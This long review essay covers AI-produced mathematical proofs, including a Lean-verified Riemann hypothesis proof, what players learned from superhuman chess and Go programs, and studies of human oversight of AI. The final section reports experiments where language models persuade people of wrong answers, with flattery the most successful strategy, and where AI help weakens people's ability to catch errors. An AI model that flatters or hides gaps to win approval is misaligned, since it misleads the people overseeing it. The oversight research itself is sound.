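On October 6, OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had completely solved 63% of them and special cases of another 27%. Its model tried about 4,000 problems, and each published result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues say repairs are normal in mathematics at this level.

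The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast program can approximate the best answer to an optimization problem. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving it for years and was as well prepared as almost anyone to read the paper, but she found it impossible to read without AI help. The paper relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied, many of its citations were irrelevant, and its central construction was unlike anything she knew. When she asked GPT-6 Astra what one component of the proof guaranteed, it combined claims from across the paper into a reasonable statement.

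So what Moshkovitz wanted to know was in the paper but hard to see, and an AI could partly fix this on request. These were her impressions after one evening. Finding a clear statement of a component is also much easier than understanding why the whole proof works.

The set theorist Asaf Karagila had a similar reaction to a paper in his own field, on whether a statement called the Partition Principle implies the axiom of choice. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics* (2026), he says he looked at the paper only briefly but found it unclear and muddled. It proved things he wouldn't expect such a paper to prove, and stated them strangely. He can normally skim a set theory paper and get a good idea of what is going on, but skimming depends on familiar patterns, and this paper had few of them.

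The Lean proofs had a different weakness, because by October 10 nobody had confirmed that their formal statements matched the original problems. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out on November 12 that people still hadn't run the standard tests on many of the proofs. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof. Someone who studies the written proof is therefore learning an argument that the computer never checked.

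The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton object to the whole approach. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing, generalizing and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to the 722 manuscripts in the October release. They argue that so many manuscripts use up the limited human attention the process needs, and that posting a result is not the same as submitting it to the community.

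This is a serious problem if releases keep coming, but experts could fairly easily divide the work of understanding one such release. If each problem took one expert a month to digest, 372 problems would take 31 years of expert time, but 100 suitable experts could finish in under four months. Aaronson expects the effort to be worthwhile because he thinks mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all these papers could use them to do many other things, some of them practical.

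OpenAI changed its approach later that month. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that OpenAI had given its next results to expert "shepherds" to complete. Each result then has someone who can answer questions about it, as Soviet mathematics did when it reached the West. However, OpenAI can publish this way only as fast as it can find shepherds.

### The proof of November 20

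The Riemann hypothesis is harder to divide among readers because it is a single theorem with a single very long proof. It concerns the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which correspond to points on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the vertical line at horizontal position ½.

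*The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an interactive site that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made for Casey Dunn, explains how this relates to primes. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so the sum above equals a product with one factor for each prime. The function's properties therefore reflect how the primes are distributed. If the zeros all lie on the line, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

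On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he released no paper, only a four-page note and Lean code. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, puts the code at 17,507,967 lines in 175,187 files, only one of which contained any comments.

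Alpöge guided the work, but he said that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he was presenting a complete proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it. He had little expertise in one of the main areas it used. So at the time of release, nobody, including Alpöge, could have explained the whole proof.

### One day to check it

Computers established that the proof was correct in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it met four criteria, which Buzzard had set out the week before:

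- The formal statement is the right one. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did checkers that other people had written in several programming languages.

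Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. The checks also ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. The exported proof is 7.7 gigabytes when compressed. A person taking in ten bits per second, day and night, would need nearly 200 years to get through it.

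Proofs written by people aren't always easier to trust. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which was written without AI. An expert had already been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Torres records both events, and the contrast favors the view that checking can replace understanding, because people had firm grounds to trust 17 million lines they couldn't read before they had such grounds for a draft that people could read.

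### From 17.5 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers began by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use. According to Jay's (2026) Chinese news report, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, this could remove only about 8% of the lines, and the shortened version never compiled. The final argument made up just 6.6% of the proof. Almost all the rest built tools for it, including whole mathematical theories that Mathlib lacked. By November 26, further work by the volunteers had reduced the total by about a fifth.

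A much larger reduction came from rewriting the proof. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two new versions that prove the same theorems. One has about 76,000 lines of code. The other, written for human readers, has about 300,000, or 478,000 with comments and blank lines. By the next day, Rubinstein had confirmed that the shorter version passed every check, including checks by six kernels (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

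The table below assumes that someone reads one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

| Version | Lines | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| Original, November 20 | 17.5 million | 24 years |
| After the volunteers' trimming, November 26 | 13.7 million | 19 years |
| Readable edition, with comments and blank lines | 478,000 | 8 months |
| Readable edition, code only | 300,000 | 5 months |
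| Compact edition, code only | 76,000 | 5 weeks |

Ten seconds is enough to read most lines but not to understand the difficult ones, so these times are useful mainly for comparison. Page counts are even less reliable. News reports put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge had mentioned this number in a footnote, as something he did to amuse himself. Jay used the same number to estimate that the compact edition would fill fewer than 1,300 ordinary pages, so that estimate is no more reliable.

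Cutting the code from 17.5 million lines to 300,000 made it 58 times shorter, but that figure overstates how much AI helped people understand the proof. The size of the cut depends on how wasteful the first version was as well as on how good the second is, so a machine proof that starts out well organized would have less to remove. If the cut is still counted as a 58-fold gain for the reader, then by the catch-up formula the gain would last about 21 months at the current pace of machine progress.

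The rewrite may also be hard to repeat. Dehaye reports that people made more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition in the next two days, yet it stayed at about 480,000 lines. The number of definitions and theorems the final result depends on fell by only 1.5%. Dehaye suspects that a much shorter proof would need a new mathematical idea, but two days is a short time to find one.

Letovsky proposed measuring a proof's clarity by its length, and by that standard the compact edition is much clearer. But the edition Sernau's team wrote for people has about four times as much code, plus documentation and a guide to navigating it.

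### How the proof works, in outline

Anyone who wants the main idea can start with an illustrated atlas that appeared within a day of the release. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components, links each step to the code, and summarizes the argument in three stages:

1. Take a certain sum over the primes up to *x* and subtract its expected value. The proof shows that suitable combinations of these remainders never rise much above √*x* throughout certain long ranges. If a range starts at 10,000, for example, it ends at a million. There are such ranges as far out as anyone cares to look.
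2. A zero to the right of the line would add a wave to the remainder, and the wave would grow faster than √*x*. If the zero's horizontal position were 0.6, the wave would grow like *x*^0.6. When *x* is a trillion, √*x* is a million, but *x*^0.6 is about 16 million. The wave would eventually break the limit from the first stage, so there can be no such zero.
3. The zeros that the hypothesis concerns come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left, so they are all on the line.

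The second and third stages use methods that number theorists already understood. The first is harder to follow because it obtains its limit from long chains of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. A chain has about √*x* links, or a million when *x* is a trillion. If the links work alike, a human reader may only need to understand one link and how it connects to the next.

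The atlas explains least about the first stage, which establishes the limit. Its makers had a computer check the later stages separately, with the limit as an assumption. For the limit, they mostly found the relevant passages in the code and read them. They checked only some of those passages individually, although independent checkers had accepted the whole proof.

### The part that the guides leave out

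Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide in the style of a traditional paper with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first version, which appeared on November 21, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and an inequality called (M), which plays the role of the limit in the atlas. Rubinstein proves the two estimates from published theorems but does not prove (M). He reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language, none of which he proves outright, and says what he has taken from the Lean code. He also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the code uses.

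The latest of these guides, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), is dated December 2 and builds on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. It gives a short derivation that needs to examine a sum over primes only at fourth powers, such as 1, 16, 81 and 256. These widely spaced points are enough to reveal a zero in the wrong place. Holtz also puts the remaining arithmetic estimate in a simpler form, but states that the paper does not derive the bound it needs.

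All three works therefore explain why the Riemann hypothesis follows from a bound on the primes, but not why the bound holds, which is the new and difficult part. Understandably, people explain first what they already know how to explain. The guides have still made the gap much smaller. On November 20, a mathematician looking for the main idea had 175,187 files to search. By December 2, they could start from a specific estimate and a list of what someone would have to prove to establish it.

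The guide also names thirteen unproved hypotheses, which makes it easy to see what is missing. An AI rewarded for its readers' approval might have hidden them behind a smooth paragraph. Naming them makes the guide less satisfying to read, but it keeps readers from thinking they understand more than they do.

A different aid shows how the original code fits together. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* draws each of the 175,187 files as a rectangle that readers can click to see the code. They can color the map by subject or highlight the files that mention a particular term. The longest chain of files in which each relies on the next has only 203 links, so many of the files don't rely on each other. This is encouraging for a community that wants to divide up the reading, although some of those files may make sense only as parts of the same idea.

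The treemap does little to explain why the proof works. A program labels each file with a likely area of mathematics based on the terms it uses, and these labels match a language model's about half the time. One reader linked files to the steps of Alpöge's argument by searching the code for names and reading parts of it. The map would help someone decide where to look, but they would have to open the file to check its label.

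Dunn's site is for a much wider audience. Six of its eight chapters explain the zeta function, its zeros and their connection to primes, using pictures that readers can move and redraw. Explaining established ideas like these may be how AI-made representations help most people today, because good explanations of the hypothesis existed long before the proof and Claude could draw on them. Nobody had explained the new bound, so to explain it well, a system would have had to understand it first, or at least find the right way to divide it up.

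These efforts show how quickly people can now produce guides to a difficult result, but not how much AI contributed to that speed. Experts did much of the work, and the problem's importance attracted more of them than an ordinary theorem would. No one has reported testing readers as described earlier, by having them apply the argument to a new case without looking at the guide.

### Five stages from proof to textbook

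The mathematician Terence Tao had anticipated much of this in August. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes solving a problem as a process with five stages:

1. generating a proof
2. verifying it
3. writing it up so that others can follow it
4. getting the community to digest and accept it, partly through refereeing and publication
5. making it part of the standard theory of the field, which he calls canonicalization

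Tao expects AI to speed up the early stages most, so that results pile up in front of the later ones, which he calls "proof indigestion." The Riemann proof passed the second stage within a day of its release and is now somewhere in the third. Torres notes that Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on November 20 by how well digested they were, and put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean.

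At the third stage, Tao finds that AI writing often explains trivial points at length and new ones too briefly. In an extreme case Alpöge had seen, Claude's written version of his proof began its first theorem by explaining that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½.

Tao expects such writing to improve but thinks it can also become too smooth. When people write up a proof, they usually leave traces of the parts they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. A polished AI version can make every step look equally easy. As a young man, Tao filled a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

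A better system could mark the steps it had difficulty with, but only if readers had some information about how it found the proof. Leech and colleagues say only ten of OpenAI's October results came with even a compressed summary of the model's attempts.

Tao considers canonicalization the most valuable stage and the least open to AI tools. In this stage, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, and connect it to the rest of the field. This takes a broad consensus that no author or tool can produce alone. Dehaye gives a small example from the shortened Riemann proof, which at one point uses a positive number without calculating its value. A computer can check the proof without that value, but mathematicians want a convention that fixes it. The Lean community was inclined toward a convention that had historical precedent but that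 others might dislike, and no proof checker can settle that kind of choice.

Tao is right that people have to make these decisions, but much of the work behind them doesn't require consensus. Sernau's team and Claude replaced the first proof with a far better organized one in five days, and they could presumably produce several more for mathematicians to choose from. Producing versions this quickly could also make agreement harder, because a standard theory has to stay the same long enough for people to learn it. If a new version appeared every five days and took five weeks to read, a careful reader would finish one version in seven and would probably have learned definitions that the latest version no longer used.

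### Whether it counts as a proof

Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge seems to accept much of this. He called his release only a step and promised to understand the argument and write it up properly. He also expected others to simplify it massively, probably right away, and they did make it much shorter.

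In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede take a stricter view of what proofs are for. They say proofs have historically been things that mathematicians could grasp and share. A proof gives someone their own reason to believe a theorem, because they can in principle go through it without trusting anyone else. Formal proofs used to back up arguments that people already understood, but Alpöge released a formal proof without such an argument.

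The objection is right about what was missing, but it is a less convincing reason to deny that the theorem has a proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the file and check it in minutes without having to trust Alpöge. They have to trust the checker and the hardware, but a person who spends years on a long written proof has to trust their own attention and memory, which are more error-prone. Intelligibility also comes in degrees and can change. If people explain the bound next year, the code from November 20 will be unchanged, so it seems simpler to say that they came to understand a proof they already had.

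It is still unclear whether they will, because only 15 days have passed since the release. Someone who began the compact edition on the day it appeared, reading a line every ten seconds, would not finish until around the new year. Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years, and if he is right, the slow progress on the bound so far is not a sign of failure. The speed of the rewriting is also weak evidence of success, since a shorter file helps only if people can learn what is in it. If a mathematician who had no part in the work could explain the bound at a blackboard, or use the same idea on a different problem without help from a machine, that would be much better evidence than another reduction in the number of lines.

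## What chess and Go players have learned from superhuman programs

Mathematicians have had the Riemann proof for about two weeks, but chess and Go players have spent years training with programs stronger than they are. Chess engines caught up with the best human players in the early 2000s, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players can't use these programs during a tournament game, so their moves show what they have learned well enough to use alone.

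### Finding unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

For every chess position, AlphaZero's network computes thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights on these numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had also considered, and looked for weights *v* such that

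*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

where *z*⁺ₜ holds the network's numbers *t* moves into the preferred line and *z*⁻ₜ holds them at the same point in the worse one. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Suppose there were only two numbers, which went from (3, 1) to (4, 2) in the preferred line and from (1, 1) to (2, 2) in the worse one. The weights (1, 0) give 3 and 4 for the preferred line but only 1 and 2 for the other. They ignore the second number, which doesn't distinguish the two lines. Schut and colleagues likewise favored weights that ignored as many numbers as possible. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

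They looked for advanced ideas in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions using the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It learned much more from these than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
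- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept those that AlphaZero's games rebuilt better. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would pass both filters. Many of the others would be familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so a candidate that fails isn't necessarily too hard for people.

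The concepts came from late stages of the network's computation. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to look there. In another strong chess network, the researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength.

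### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, with no verbal explanation, unlike in the conversations proposed in agentic interpretability.

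| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The paper prints the fourth grandmaster's final score as 7 of 15, but the improvement it reports fits 16.)

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 46%. Scores went up for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because whole-number scores with that pattern of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant with the larger error, though less clearly.

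The larger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters, though the AI students had one in effect, because some of them trained on random positions. No grandmasters solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, or after studying unrelated ones, so the players may have improved because they got used to the format or because the second set happened to be easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may also have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, and they call the result a proof of concept.

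In one puzzle that shows what the grandmasters had to learn, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. If the pawn had not advanced, White would have been losing.

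The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four. But Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the concept's puzzles had in common, so the player may have gained a feel for good moves without being able to explain them. To test for understanding, an experimenter could put the pawn back and ask the player whether the sacrifice still works.

### Go after AlphaGo

Studies of professional Go offer far more data. They usually measure a move by how much it lowers a player's chance of winning, as estimated by a superhuman program. If the best move would leave a 55% chance and the player's move leaves 52%, the loss is three percentage points. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) applied this method to 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found an average loss of 3.5%.

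In a 2023 study, Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They found that players made better moves and tried more new ones after superhuman programs appeared, as Beheim (2025) recounts in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. New moves also became associated with better decisions.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarizes two studies that help show the size and cause of the improvement. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves was fairly stable until a free superhuman program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and leveled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The second, another study by Shin and colleagues, compared professionals who had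 access to such a program with players who lacked it while serving in the Korean army. The soldiers showed no significant improvement. This comparison is better evidence than a rising average that the programs caused the gain, though military service may also have left less time for practice.

A quick rise followed by a plateau fits a constant-factor gain. If learning from the program had also made players better at learning from it, their improvement should have continued or sped up.

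Players' style changed as well. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, treat the board as a network of stone groups and contested areas, and calculate how strongly these depend on one another, a quantity they call tension. In a simplified case, if four groups all affect each other with strength *w*, the tension is 3*w*. If they form two separate pairs, the tension is *w*, and a player can think about each pair separately.

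Tension in professional Go games began to rise around 2008, when programs were improving but still weaker than professionals. It peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed above its old level. Professionals now play positions almost as tense as those in games between strong engines. But in evenly balanced games, their error rate climbs through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulate, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that working memory is the reason. This fits the experiments in which people could not relate five interacting factors, but nobody tested these players' working memory. Tension is a poor measure of skill, since beginners' games and random moves produce more of it.

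### Who gained, and when

Elite chess players gained less from the new programs. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million moves from leading players' games between 1985 and 2021 with the choices of Stockfish, a top engine. The 20 best players began to improve in the mid-to-late 1990s and leveled off in the early 2010s. The best players under 20 improved suddenly around 1999, when they had powerful home computers and the internet. The best players' moves did not clearly improve after AlphaZero and similar engines arrived in the late 2010s.

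World champion Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero, began to sacrifice pieces more often for long-term advantages, and went 125 games without a loss. His moves in 2018 and 2019 were among his best, but by Stockfish's standard they were slightly weaker than his moves in the early 2010s.

The games probably differ because experts learn the most from a program when it first overtakes them. Before AlphaGo, the best Go program was much weaker than professionals. Chess players had already trained with superhuman engines for about a decade, and newer engines were only slightly stronger. Gaessler and Piezunka's study of the 1980s supports this explanation. West German chess players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who mostly could not, but the computers helped only people who were weaker than the machine.

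### Whether everyone now plays alike

Players who learn from the same program might all end up playing the same way. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, human Go moves have matched the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, when such programs became public.

Beheim, however, finds that openings did not become more uniform at that point. He examined the first two moves of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and calculated the effective number of openings. Four equally common openings count as four, but if one accounts for nearly every game, the number falls close to one. The effective number was lowest in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no major new family of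 openings appeared.

These findings are compatible because two moves are a small part of a game. Players can vary their openings and still copy the machine's reply to each one. They can also copy a new move, since a machine's suggestion is new the first time a person plays it, even if hundreds of others play it the following week.

### The gap to the machines

Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, the one Leviathan and colleagues borrowed to compare generated web pages, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. These approximate ratings from Bilalić and colleagues and Beheim show how the gap changed:

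| Game and period | Best human | Best program | Program's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, before AlphaZero | 2,850 | 3,050 | 200 |
| Chess, Stockfish 16 | 2,851 | 3,550 | 700 |
| Go, before AlphaGo | 3,900 | 2,000 | −1,900 |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | 3,900 | 5,185 | 1,285 |

If a program leads a human by 700 rating points, the human should score less than two points in 100 games, mostly from draws. If it leads by 1,285, the human should win about one game in 1,600.

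The gap in chess therefore widened, though the exact increase is uncertain because the engine ratings come from different lists. The top human rating rose from 2,720 in 1985 to 2,872 in 2013, and its next peak, in 2019, was no higher. The best available engine covered almost the same range in four years, from 2002 to 2006.

Go programs improved even faster. After losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go." *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11 a few months later. That margin is a gain of about 360 Elo points.

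Ratings can hide human progress because they measure players against each other. If every professional improved equally, all their ratings would stay the same. Measured against a fixed program, Go professionals did get closer to machine play, by about two percentage points per move. But the best programs also improved, so the professionals did not necessarily get closer to them.

### What carries over from games

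Games are unusually well suited to learning from a machine. A program can evaluate a move within seconds, and the player finds out who won within hours. Someone who misunderstands a machine's policy advice may not find out for years, if ever. The rules of a game also stay the same, so a concept learned in one game is useful in thousands of others, whereas each new machine proof may require different concepts. A chess position has at most 32 pieces, all visible at once, and a player can usually judge it without knowing how it arose, but the reader of a long argument has to remember what came before.

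In another way, games understate how well people could follow a machine's reasoning. A tournament player has to find good moves alone and against the clock, while someone supervising an AI could take notes, ask it questions and use other programs. Understanding a plan is also easier than inventing it. The grandmasters praised several of AlphaZero's ideas that they had failed to find, so a 700-point gap in playing strength doesn't mean an equally large gap in understanding. None of these studies measured how well players could explain a machine's moves, which is closer to what a supervisor would have to do.

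The teaching method could be useful elsewhere, because researchers can try lessons on a weaker AI before taking up experts' time. But Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's move. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero has shown its strength by winning. In a subject without a clear score, students would also get credit under the same test for learning the machine's mistakes.

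## Do AI explanations improve judgement or only confidence?

Someone who reads an AI's explanation of a contract or a proof may not find out quickly that they have misunderstood it, as a chess player would. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people judge answers or learn material with AI help. The most informative ones test what people get right when the AI is wrong, or what they can still do when they no longer have its help.

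### The illusion of understanding

Rozenblit and Keil found that people felt they understood bicycles and zippers until they had to explain them in detail, and then their confidence fell sharply. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar result by Chromik and colleagues. People who read explanations of an AI system's decisions felt they understood the system, but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

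To detect the illusion, a study has to measure people's feeling of understanding separately from their ability. Suppose people who read an explanation rate their understanding at 8 out of 10, and people who read nothing rate theirs at 5. If both groups predict 60% of new cases correctly, the explanation has raised only confidence. Ratings alone can't show whether ability improved too. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding AI-written text to pictures of how an AI system makes decisions significantly raised people's perceived understanding and trust, but the illusion alone would produce the same ratings.

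When an AI expresses high confidence, people can also become more confident in their own judgments. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomized experiment by Li and colleagues in which this effect persisted after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

### An adviser that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI gives them only bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers used the fifth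 to measure how much influence the model had by then.

Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the model 67% of the time if it had been right before, and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Without that feedback, participants followed the model 38% of the time if it had always been right, and 48% of the time if it had always been wrong.

The conversations gave people many arguments to evaluate, but this didn't help them much. True answers were easier to argue for than false ones only when the participant had started out very confident. Flattery was the model strategy most associated with success. Students in a preliminary test had scored 47% on these questions, no better than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to test the arguments against. Their position resembled that of someone supervising a more capable AI, but not that of an expert working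 in their own field.

### Correcting the machine's mistakes

A human judge improves an AI's answers mainly by catching its errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly, with 416 people recruited online and 3,957 questions from safety work, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or a model is lying. Three people judged each question. Without help, their most common answer was right on 62.5% of questions, while the AI model Sonnet was right on 65.3%.

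One form of help showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The other used Gemini to divide the question into parts and fill in the ones it was sure of. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the first and 64.5% with the second, but this hides two large effects that nearly cancel out:

| Form of help | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right |
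|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | fell from 36.7% to 20.6% | rose 7.3 points |
| Divided question (Gemini) | fell from 36.2% to 21.8% | rose 11.5 points |

Without Sonnet's help, people had the right answer on 12.7% of items where Sonnet had the wrong one, as a share of all items. With its help, that share fell to about 7%. People were therefore much less useful as a check on the model, even though their scores looked about the same. In one of the eight sets of questions, when Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another of its three answers was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top choice, so either its reasons persuaded them or they found the same mistake tempting. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not randomize who got help, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

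*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in an experiment that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were correct or incorrect. Sources increased reliance on correct answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, which suggests that people could lose a useful warning if models learn to write more smoothly.

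Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini, with help from an AI that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. On the 280 sentences where this AI was least confident, showing its reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when it was right but significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did not lower it when the AI was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

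The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. The best overall result, 91.3%, came from having the AI handle the sentences it was confident about and people with quotations handle the rest. This depended on the AI tending to be less confident when it was wrong. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between human and AI answers on their safety questions and on average found no gain over the better of the two.

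### Debates in front of human judges

In theory, debate is another way to keep a persuasive explanation in check, because an equally capable opponent argues against it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people each chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main experiment, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

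Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where a single AI argued for one statement and the judge questioned it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages match 38 correct judges out of 92 before the debate and 53 after, while guessing would give 46 on average and often as many as 53. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that debate weakened wrong beliefs than that it led people to the truth.

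More confident judges were more often right. Of the judges who had read a debate, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident afterwards. Only about a quarter of judgments were made with that much confidence. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), though, AI models playing people with particular backgrounds judged debates about COVID-19 more accurately than humans did (78.5% against 70.1%). In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less, but those that kept their own beliefs were often above 80% before the debate. Earlier studies also had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but it helped much less consistently when the judge had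 all the information.

### Better than people alone, worse than the AI alone

Meta-analyses combine experiments like these by converting each result into an effect size *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. An effect of 0.5 means the average person in one group does better than about 69% of people in the other.

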